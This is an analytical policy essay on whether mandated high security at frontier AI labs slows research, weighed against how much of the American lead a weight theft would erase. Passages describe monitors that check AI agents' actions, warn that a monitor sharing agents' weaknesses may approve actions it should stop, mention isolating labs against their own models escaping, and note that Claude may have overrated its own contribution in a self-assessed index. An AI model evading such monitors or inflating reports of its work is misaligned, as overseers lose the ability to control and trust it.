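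The best data come from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI restricted the service that ran code during training, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning then fell sharply while teams changed how they worked. But this drop includes the two-week pause, and most of the chip use in Astra-class runs before 7 August went to testing the new safety and security measures, so we can't use the drop to measure how much the restrictions alone slowed research.

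On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments, partly to protect its weights. The measures OpenAI listed included stronger weight protections and encryption, isolated test environments, and restricted access to networks and tools. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent. The rise offset about 85 percent of the fall.

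These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter before the change to about a tenth afterwards. Total computing power in those workloads fell by only about 2 percent, so OpenAI's researchers evidently found other uses for most of the chips they could no longer use for Astra. When rules cover only the best model, a lab can keep working on its other models. But the figures don't measure how much researchers learned, and a week of experiments on an older model may contribute less to the next model than a week on the best one. They also don't show what would happen if the whole lab had to move onto an isolated network at once.

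Supporters of a mandate can take some encouragement from another figure in the same report. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in records that go back to January 2025. More computing power and better coding agents probably explain much of this, and the measure would leave out anyone whom the restrictions had stopped completely. Still, the new rules didn't prevent the researchers who could continue from running more experiments per person than before.

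The delays to large projects were longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. If the large run stopped on 20 July, it lost nearly six weeks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because of extra safety work.

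OpenAI's new monitoring can also interrupt work. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert is for a suspected violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. How much this slows research depends heavily on how often the system raises false alarms, which OpenAI hasn't published.

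Outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is a cost of weak security, and a lab that avoided such an incident would save the money and the weeks of disruption.

### What other secret research can tell us

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to know only what they needed for their own jobs. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers who operated calculating machines there solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the calculations were for. After Robert Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier pace.

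Feynman told the story from memory, and the group also found better ways to organise the work. AI researchers would know the purpose of their lab even under strict security, so they have less to lose than the soldiers did. But people who understand a whole project can suggest improvements that nobody would think to ask them for, and dividing teams could mean fewer of these suggestions.

Los Alamos let its scientists discuss their work fairly freely inside the fence. An AI lab could copy this by putting strong protection around the whole lab and fewer barriers between its teams. That would slow research less, but it would leave the lab vulnerable to theft by insiders. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

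A recent US law bars people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who aren't US residents from working at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. According to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025), about 60 non-citizens, mostly from China, lost access to the Lawrence Livermore campus in February 2025 and had to work in a building elsewhere. One physicist could still run simulations and analyse data there, but some colleagues lacked the equipment to continue their experiments.

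Excluded AI researchers might be worse off than that physicist. They also work on computers, but under the draft SL5 standard they could reach the isolated network only from inside a secure area. The laboratories didn't tell Physics Today how the exclusion had affected their research, and Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thought it would take years to understand the harm. He argued that staying ahead requires attracting the smartest people and then managing the risk. Physics Today also reported that some academics of Chinese origin whom the rule didn't cover had stopped applying for federal grants out of caution.

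If a lab hires the equivalent of 40 percent of its staff each year and each new hire waits six months for clearance, the equivalent of 20 percent of its staff will be waiting at any time. With a two-month wait, as in *AI 2027*, the share falls to about 7 percent. The hiring rate and the six-month wait are illustrative. A lab that lets new staff start on less sensitive work while they wait, as the draft standard allows, would lose less. A fast-growing lab has more to lose from slow vetting than a stable government laboratory.

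Aschenbrenner cites trading firms as companies that keep secrets well, but nobody can measure how much secrecy slows them down, because nobody can observe the same firm without its secrecy rules.

### What the published numbers measure

Few numbers exist, and they measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it describes | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Slowdown if every lab tightens security | Aschenbrenner's illustration |
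| 50 percent | Slowdown if a lab lost all its human researchers in June 2027 | *AI 2027*'s forecast |
| 3 times | Overall progress if every employee worked ten times faster | AI Lab Watch's estimate |
| 2 weeks | Pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | OpenAI's account of its own decision |
| 59.2 percent | Fall in computing power for Astra-class models in one week | OpenAI's measurement |
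| 20 percent | Computing power for monitoring, relative to the models monitored | OpenAI's estimate for its own systems |
| 9 times | Gain in pace after soldiers learned the purpose of their work | Feynman's recollection |

Nobody has published a measurement of how much strict security slows research at a frontier lab. OpenAI's figures come closest, but they are about computing power or a deliberate pause. RAND interviewed 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, 8 of them in security, who would have been well placed to estimate the slowdown. But the scores it collected from its experts are estimates of how likely different attacks are to succeed. Official cost studies in other industries, such as the one for chemical plants, estimate the cost of complying with rules, so they are little help in estimating delays to experiments.

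Because the slowdown hasn't been measured, people can hold very different beliefs about its size. Someone who imagines a small enclave around the best model's weights can reasonably expect research to slow by a few percent, while someone who imagines everything on RAND's SL5 list can expect it to slow by half or more. They may agree about security and disagree only about what a mandate would require. A government that specified the measures in detail could at least ask labs to estimate how much each one would slow research.

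### Why safety research may suffer more

Strict security may slow safety research more than it slows research that makes models more capable. Much current safety research depends on wide access to the strongest models. Researchers try different kinds of safety training and see how a model responds, look for holes in the systems that monitor it, or test whether weaker models can supervise it. They need these experiments because no general theory explains how advanced models behave. Rules that limit who can use the best model, and which experiments they can run on it, therefore affect a large part of safety researchers' work.

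Capability researchers can often test a new training method on small models first. Suppose security doubles the time that affected work takes, and that it affects 20 percent of capability research and 60 percent of safety research. Capability research would then slow by 17 percent and safety research by 38 percent. The 20 and 60 percent figures are guesses, and the effect would vary within each field. People designing better tests of dangerous behaviour could do much of their work outside the secured systems, while someone fine-tuning the newest model for better performance would face the same restrictions as a safety researcher.

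Safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training does, Anthropic has pointed out, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. If safety progress depends more on people, a lab can't make up for lost staff time as easily by adding chips.

Outside researchers may have even more trouble. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Under the draft SL5 standard, those evaluators would need the highest level of vetting or a constant escort to enter the secure area. A mandate could therefore reduce outside scrutiny unless it also provided for cleared evaluators.

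A lab can limit this harm by choosing which teams get access first. When OpenAI moved research into its new secure environments in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. This suggests that the order of access matters as much as the rules themselves. But a lab in a close race would be tempted to put the teams improving its next product first, and RAND's benchmarks don't cover which research should take priority. A legislator worried about safety could require labs to reserve access and computing power for safety research.

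Strict security can still be worth the extra delay to safety research. If a thief removes the safety training from a stolen model, the victim's safety research does nothing to make that copy safer. The delay matters most when a lab is about to train a dangerous model and still needs months of tests on the current one. Moving those tests into the secure network before the rules take effect would avoid interrupting them at that point.

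### How automation changes the cost

AI agents do a growing share of research, and some of the delays described above affect them much less than they affect people. An agent that runs inside an isolated network doesn't need a clearance, a secure desk or a journey to the office. It can also keep working on other tasks while one waits for review. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's.

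OpenAI published further figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the company estimated agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing infrastructure code, which runs and serves models. An agent could therefore watch a run overnight while researchers were at home and locked out of the network. But a lab that had to replace outside software with its own would need a lot of infrastructure code, and it couldn't yet leave all of that work to agents.

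Agents also still need human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If the agents work inside the secure network, many of the people who guide them must work there too. Automation reduces the number of people a lab needs to clear, but losing one of those people could leave several agents without guidance.

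The same progress means that keeping staff away from the best model slows research more. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic found that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it. Cutting researchers off from the newest model in August could therefore have disrupted about a quarter of the company's research, whereas doing so in February would have removed almost no AI-led work.

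Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was. Claude could have overrated its own contribution, and a share of tasks isn't the same as a share of progress. But the rise since February is large enough that a considerable error wouldn't erase the trend.

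OpenAI's results give a rough estimate of how much researchers would lose by using an older model. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without help 23 percent of the time in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. If security limited researchers to tools seven months old, agents might complete half as many of the shorter tasks without help, and little more than a third as many of the longer ones. Some of the improvement may come from better software around the models and changes in the tasks, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the model alone.

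Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers could still use the best model by sending it questions from outside the enclave. Research would slow much more if the lab also stopped most staff from using the model because it didn't trust them or the model.

Automation also increases the proportion by which human approval slows work. If a task takes a person ten hours and then waits one hour for sign-off, the wait reduces the pace by 9 percent. If an agent does the task in one hour, the same wait cuts the pace by half. The automated lab still finishes much sooner than the human one, but an equally automated rival that skips the approval finishes twice as fast. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks in research, and sign-off by a second person could easily be one of them.

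A lab could automate most approvals too. Anthropic's real-time monitoring checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. If people had needed to approve one decision in a thousand, they would have faced more than a million requests that month. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends about 50 of them to people. These figures don't cover how long each check takes or how many harmful actions the systems miss, but they show that a lab can examine agents' work on a scale that human reviewers couldn't manage.

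Such a system requires less trust in people but more in models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. That could remove much of the waiting that strict security causes, but a monitor that shares the weaknesses of the agents it watches may approve actions it should stop. If a government accepted automated checks in place of a second person, American labs would lose less speed, but the protection would depend on how well the models check.

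## How much of a lead a theft would take away

A slowdown is worth accepting only if it protects more of the lead than it uses up. A lab that works 10 percent slower for a year loses 1.2 months of progress. A theft could take away much more than that or almost nothing, depending on what the thief can do with the weights and how far behind the thief was.

### What the weights are worth to a thief

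A thief with enough chips can start using a stolen model almost immediately. A state, for example, could use it to look for flaws in foreign software.

The stolen model could also speed up the thief's own AI research, but Chinese labs already use American models for this. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to write and analyse its own software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. If a model is already on sale, stealing it mainly gives the thief unlimited use without safeguards. A thief gains much more from stealing an unreleased model, because nobody outside the lab can use it yet.

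A thief could also train the stolen model further or distil it into a new one. Someone who distils a model through an ordinary account usually sees only the text of its answers, but someone with the weights can also record the probability the model gave to every possible next token, so the new model learns more from each answer. The thief doesn't need accounts, either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, relays Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies held at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 90 billion tokens, assuming an illustrative 2,000 tokens per exchange. Someone with the weights could generate that much text for under $450,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, though the largest models of 2026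 may cost more to run.

Chips limit how much a thief can do with a stolen model. A rival with a fifth of an American lab's computing power can run only about a fifth as many copies of the same model, and those copies take chips away from its own training runs. Evidence on Chinese labs' computing power is patchy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite public reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run of V3, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, September 2026) reported that Chinese labs were still narrowing the gap with less computing power by using it more efficiently. Labs used to working with few chips may get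 more out of a stolen model than their chip counts suggest.

The thief also lacks instructions for building the next model. The weights reveal some of the methods behind them, but they don't show how the lab prepared its data or which experiments failed.

A theft erases less of a lead as the stolen model becomes outdated. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind an American lab, both progress at the same pace, and the Chinese lab steals the American lab's best model but can only run it. On the first day, the theft erases the whole six-month lead. Three months later, the American lab is three months ahead of the stolen model, so the theft erases only three months of the lead. After six months, the Chinese lab's own research reaches the stolen model's level, and the theft no longer erases any of the lead. Averaged over those six months, the theft erased three months of lead.

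The gain lasts if the thief can use the model to improve its own research. As a hypothetical example, if the stolen model made the Chinese lab's research 50 percent faster for six months, the lab would make nine months' worth of progress in that time and keep the three-month gain after the model was out of date. Stealing a model that can automate research would therefore do more damage than stealing a good chatbot.

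### The break-even

Counted in months of lead, strict security pays when

slowdown × period < fall in the chance of theft × months a theft would erase

Security preserves a lead on balance only if the lead it can be expected to save is larger than the lead it uses up by slowing research. The expected saving is the lead a theft would erase multiplied by the reduction in the chance of theft. A 10 percent slowdown over 12 months uses up 1.2 months. If a theft would erase 6 months, security must therefore cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, for example from 35 percent to below 15. A 50 percent slowdown uses up 6 months, so even cutting the chance of theft from 100 percent to zero would only break even.

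The table shows how far security must reduce the chance of theft over 12 months, in percentage points, to break even. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Slowdown | Lead used up | Theft erases 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 20 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 40 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 80 | 40 | 27 | 20 |
| 30% | 3.6 months | Never pays | 60 | 40 | 30 |
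| 50% | 6 months | Never pays | Never pays | 67 | 50 |

How long strict security lasts matters as much as how much it slows research. If a lab needed it for only three months, while it held an unusually valuable model, a 10 percent slowdown would use up 0.3 months of its lead. If a theft would take away 6 months of lead, security would have to cut the chance of theft during those three months by only 5 percentage points to make up for the slowdown. Over two years, it would have to cut the chance by 40 points, though a thief would also have more time to succeed.

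The benefit of security is limited by how likely theft would be without it, and nobody has measured that likelihood. Dean's November 2024 poll, in which most respondents thought that a state would most likely steal frontier weights before 2030, gives a rough idea. If "most likely" means a 50 to 90 percent chance over five years, spread evenly, the chance in any one year is about 13 to 37 percent. If a theft would erase 6 months of lead, perfect security would save about 0.8 to 2.2 months a year on average, enough to justify a slowdown of roughly 6 to 18 percent.

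On those assumptions, a year of strict security could be worth a mild slowdown but not a severe one. But the risk probably varies over the year. A thief who expects to succeed only once has a reason to wait for a model worth stealing, as China does in *AI 2027*, so the chance of theft should be highest when the lab has most to lose. The case for strict security is much stronger in those months than in an average year.

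### What the formula leaves out

A terrorist group that stole a model and used it to make a weapon might do enormous harm without shortening the American lead, so the formula doesn't count the benefit of preventing that theft. This omission is a weaker argument for strict security than it may seem, because RAND expects SL3 to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations. Strict security would still help if terrorists got the model from a state that had stolen it, whether the state shared its copy or handled it carelessly.

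The formula also treats every month of lead as equally valuable. Losing three months of a nine-month lead might change little, but losing all of a three-month lead would leave an American lab no time to pause over a dangerous test result. A government that worries most about losing the whole lead might accept a sure loss of 1.2 months to avoid a small chance of that, even if the expected loss from theft were less than 1.2 months.

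If security slows the leading lab by a month, the most powerful models arrive later and people have more time to prepare for them. A theft that shortens the lab's lead by the same month doesn't delay those models, and it leaves two competitors with them. Someone who values time for safety work should therefore prefer the slowdown, unless the security rules slow safety research more than other research.

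The formula assumes one theft by one rival. If China and Russia might both steal the model, or China might steal each new version, security would save more. It also leaves out how isolation protects against sabotage and against the lab's own models escaping.

### How long the American lead is

A theft can't take away much more than the existing lead, so the size of that lead largely determines which column of the table applies. The best data are on open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them.

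In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score to when that model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it led all open-weight models, but its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. Lags therefore look shortest on the day a model comes out. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95.

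The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. By this measure, Chinese labs lead American ones in open-weight models by about three months, so the open-weight lag is a fair estimate of how far behind Chinese labs are. But it leaves out any better Chinese model whose weights aren't public.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of software tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the rise in Epoch AI's average suggests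 that the gap is widening.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to how far behind open models are.

Judgements and forecasts fall in the same range. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

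| Estimate of the lag | Months | Cut in the chance of theft needed for a 10% slowdown over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 | 40 points |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 | 30 points |
| Sacks's judgement, June 2026 | 6 to 9 | 13 to 20 points |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 | 12 to 15 points |

The last column assumes that a theft would erase the whole lag. A 10 percent slowdown is hard to justify by the lead alone if the lag is three months, and much easier to justify if it is nine.

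All these measures compare publicly available models, but a thief would look for the best model inside the lab. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American lab finished a model three months before releasing it, while Chinese labs released theirs immediately, a public lag of three months would mean a real lead of six. That would halve the required cut from 40 points to 20. If Chinese labs also hold models back, the real lead would be closer to the public lag.

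### What the lead would be if American labs slowed down

The left side of the formula counts every month of American slowdown as a month of lead lost, which is correct only if Chinese labs keep up their pace. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that it is more useful to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. It separates what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research.

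The formula can take account of this. Suppose both countries otherwise progress at the same pace, and a share d of Chinese progress rises and falls with the American pace. Strict security then uses up

slowdown × period × (1 − d)

months of lead. If d is one half, a 10 percent slowdown over a year costs 0.6 months instead of 1.2, and with 6 months at stake, the required cut in the chance of theft falls from 20 points to 10. If d is zero, the original formula stands.

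tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to fix. But if American labs stop it, Chinese labs will depend less on American progress, so a slowdown in American research will shrink the lead more. Stopping distillation should also widen the lead, so a theft could take away more than it would now.

### What Chinese labs have taken so far

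Nobody in this debate has pointed to a confirmed case of a state copying a frontier lab's weights. The Google engineer took code, and RAND didn't present the leaks at Meta and Mistral as state operations. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would try to hide the theft, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

Distillation is much better documented. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. The companies used "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests to American models while concealing who sent them. They spread requests over many providers and switched routes when one was blocked. The agencies also allege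 that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Figures from Anthropic, relayed by SCSP, show how quickly this can happen. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic later attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

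The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which would make d large. Their advisory gives outsiders little evidence to check this, and at least one detail conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But both of those American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the two American models for later versions, but the agencies don't say so.

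Anthropic's counts don't track the quality of the Chinese models either.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

DeepSeek has the fewest alleged exchanges with Claude, yet SCSP says its R1 model brought China closest to the American frontier. On Epoch AI's index, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 was released, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Moonshot has since built the leading open-weight model with far fewer alleged exchanges than Alibaba. These counts suggest that a lab's own engineering matters a lot, but they can't show that distillation made little difference, because they cover different periods and only Claude. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't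 separate the effects of engineering and distillation.

### How secrets get out

Even perfect protection for weights would leave a lab's methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in the RAND study of July 2026, identified 44 ways to steal them. Most of these also work against weights, but six are specific to secrets:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- learning it from former employees
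- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away.

RAND asked 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in May 2025, how feasible each attack was for each of the five kinds of attacker. The experts worried most about human spies and careless talk. They thought even an amateur could succeed through exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees or tampered open-source software, because these attacks exploit the defender's mistakes. A lab's own AI tools can also cause leaks, for example if a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase shows a researcher work from a project they don't have permission to see.

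A rival that stole a whole year's new methods, and could use all of them, would gain about as much as the frontier gains in five months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain per year. The computing power that labs used to train frontier models grew about fivefold per year. Together, these gains are equivalent to using 15 times as much computing power each year. Methods account for about 40 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale, which suits growth that multiplies, and 40 percent of a year is about five months.

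A 10 percent slowdown sets research back 1.2 months a year, so rules that protected only secrets would have to stop about a quarter of the leaks of new methods to break even. If only half of the new methods would have leaked without the rules, the rules would have to stop about half of those leaks. This estimate is rough because it relies on older efficiency data and assumes that the rival would not have found the methods itself.

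RAND's five levels of protection for secrets are designed to protect against the same attackers as SL1 to SL5. They rely mainly on dividing information into compartments so that one spy can't take everything.

| Level for secrets | Examples of what a lab adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects attacks on important machines |
| 2 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; formal exit procedures for departing staff |
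| 3 | Named compartments with lists of who may enter; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Encryption that separates compartments; false information planted to trace leaks; strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | Nobody works across the most sensitive compartments; each compartment has its own suppliers |

The rules start to constrain research noticeably at level 3. Level 5 is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several projects.

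### Guarding weights alone or guarding everything

The other channels make protecting weights alone less valuable. Suppose stealing weights would move a Chinese lab forward six months, but distillation and stolen methods would give it four of those months anyway. The theft then adds only two months, and security that slows research by 10 percent for a year would have to cut the chance of theft by 60 percentage points, instead of 20, to make up for the lost time. An opponent of a mandate can reasonably say that American labs would be slowing their research to block one channel while the others stayed open.

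Yet the same calculation also supports closing the other routes. If labs blocked distillation and protected their methods, the weights would again be worth six months to the thief, and strict security would need only the 20-point cut. China would also have more reason to steal them. A government that cracks down on distillation without improving security for weights may therefore make a theft both more likely and more damaging.

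Blocking distillation should slow research less, because the measures apply to customers, not researchers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected. But none of these measures requires an isolated network or makes a researcher wait for approval, so a government worried about research speed could sensibly start with them.

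These measures don't protect a model that a lab hasn't released. Nobody can distil a model without access to its answers, so to copy an internal model, China would need to steal the weights, obtain the methods or break into the systems that run it. If the strongest models stay inside labs for longer, or do much of the research, distillation becomes a weaker reason to doubt the value of guarding weights.

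A lab also cannot protect its methods while neglecting its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build each level of protection for secrets on top of the corresponding protections for weights, partly because a stolen model can reveal how the lab made it. They let each lab decide which methods deserve protection. An important consideration is how long a method will give the lab an advantage, which depends on how soon a rival will discover it independently and how soon something better will replace it. A lab that put only its longest-lasting methods into strict compartments could leave its other research relatively open.

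## Whether the speed argument has held mandates back

By December 2026, no American or European law required a lab to reach SL4 or SL5. Opponents of a mandate had long warned that strict security would slow research too much, and this argument may have held governments back. Governments may also have held back because they doubted the danger, disliked regulation, had no agreed standard or lacked the staff to enforce one. The texts of laws and drafts, and the reasons politicians gave for signing, vetoing or rewriting them, give some idea of how much each cause mattered.

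### What governments require

| Measure | Does it bind labs? | What it demands for weights |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No | Nothing; federal agencies should help labs guard against theft |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Only suppliers to the Pentagon, through their contracts | A security framework, which the Pentagon must write, for the AI it buys |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | A public description of how the lab protects unreleased weights, at a level the lab chooses |
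| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Much the same as California |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, July 2025 | The act does; companies choose whether to sign the code | "Adequate" protection; signatories set their own security goal |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Nothing |

The Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", treats regulation mainly as an obstacle. It also calls for military and intelligence data centres built to roughly SL5, and for technical standards to build them. The White House thus accepted that state attackers are a serious threat, but planned for that level of protection only where the government's own secrets were at stake.

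The defence act applies only to companies that want to do business with the Pentagon. Mitch and colleagues warned that strict requirements may be hard to set in a scheme of this kind, because companies can respond by not taking part.

SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. These developers must follow the framework they publish, and California can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. A lab can therefore comply by promising SL2 and delivering it, but risks a fine if it promises SL4 and falls short. Before either the California or the New York bill became law, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described them as a turn towards transparency.

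The California law also requires labs to report serious incidents, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's best model and nobody was hurt, the lab would not have to report it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act dropped the condition that an incident must cause actual harm, so a theft alone might count. In November 2026, California was still working out how to apply its law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expected its choices to affect AI rules elsewhere.

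In Europe, the March 2025 draft of the Code of Practice set a minimum equivalent to RAND's SL3. Under the final code, each signatory decides which attackers it will defend against, but these must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The change may reflect worries about the burden on companies, or only reluctance to tie a European code to one American report. Meta made the speed argument against the code as a whole when it refused to sign the final version, saying it would throttle AI development in Europe.

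### Duties that governments rejected or withdrew

California came closer to mandating strict security in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to secure their largest models before training began, including against "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for state-backed hackers and others of similar skill. It called for protections that were reasonable and suited to the risk and did not name a security level, but a regulator could have read it as demanding something like SL4 for a dangerous enough model.

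Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mainly because it judged models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. He added that it might hold back innovation. Most of the public fight was about liability and open-weight models. When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, he said it protected communities while letting the industry thrive. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect model weights, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe how they do so. Neither his veto message nor his signing statement explained that change or mentioned slower research inside labs.

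The federal government withdrew two rules that dealt directly with weights. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, and the order that followed referred to removing barriers to American innovation. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights and set security conditions for storing them abroad. The Commerce Department abandoned that rule in May, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

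Officials gave a reason resembling the speed argument for scrapping both Biden's order and the diffusion rule, but model weights were a small part of each. Biden's order also covered subjects such as hiring and civil rights, and Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal it. The diffusion rule mainly limited how many chips each country could buy, and the Commerce Department also complained that it damaged relations with friendly governments. Neither required strict security within the United States, and officials could scrap both without considering how much time researchers lose by working on isolated networks.

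### The order Trump called off

The clearest case of fear of China changing a federal AI policy came in May 2026, when Trump called off an order hours before he was due to sign it. Among other things, the order would have invited labs to show the government their most capable models before release. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

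Other accounts complicate this explanation. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several technology executives could not attend the ceremony. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relayed reports that David Sacks and industry leaders had called the president. The callers may have shared his worry about China, or they may have had commercial objections that sounded better when he framed them as concern about China.

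Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. The main change shortened the period in which the government could examine a model before other selected partners received it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the final order allows 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, quotes Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the firm. Cooksey thought Sacks had only delayed the order, because Trump had signed "practically the same document anyway".

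If the speed argument was the real reason, it led to a short delay and a shorter review, and the review was voluntary from the start. A president who hesitates over a voluntary review might well resist mandatory isolated networks, but the two burdens differ. Strict security slows the research itself, while a review delays a finished model's release to customers and researchers can carry on with the next model.

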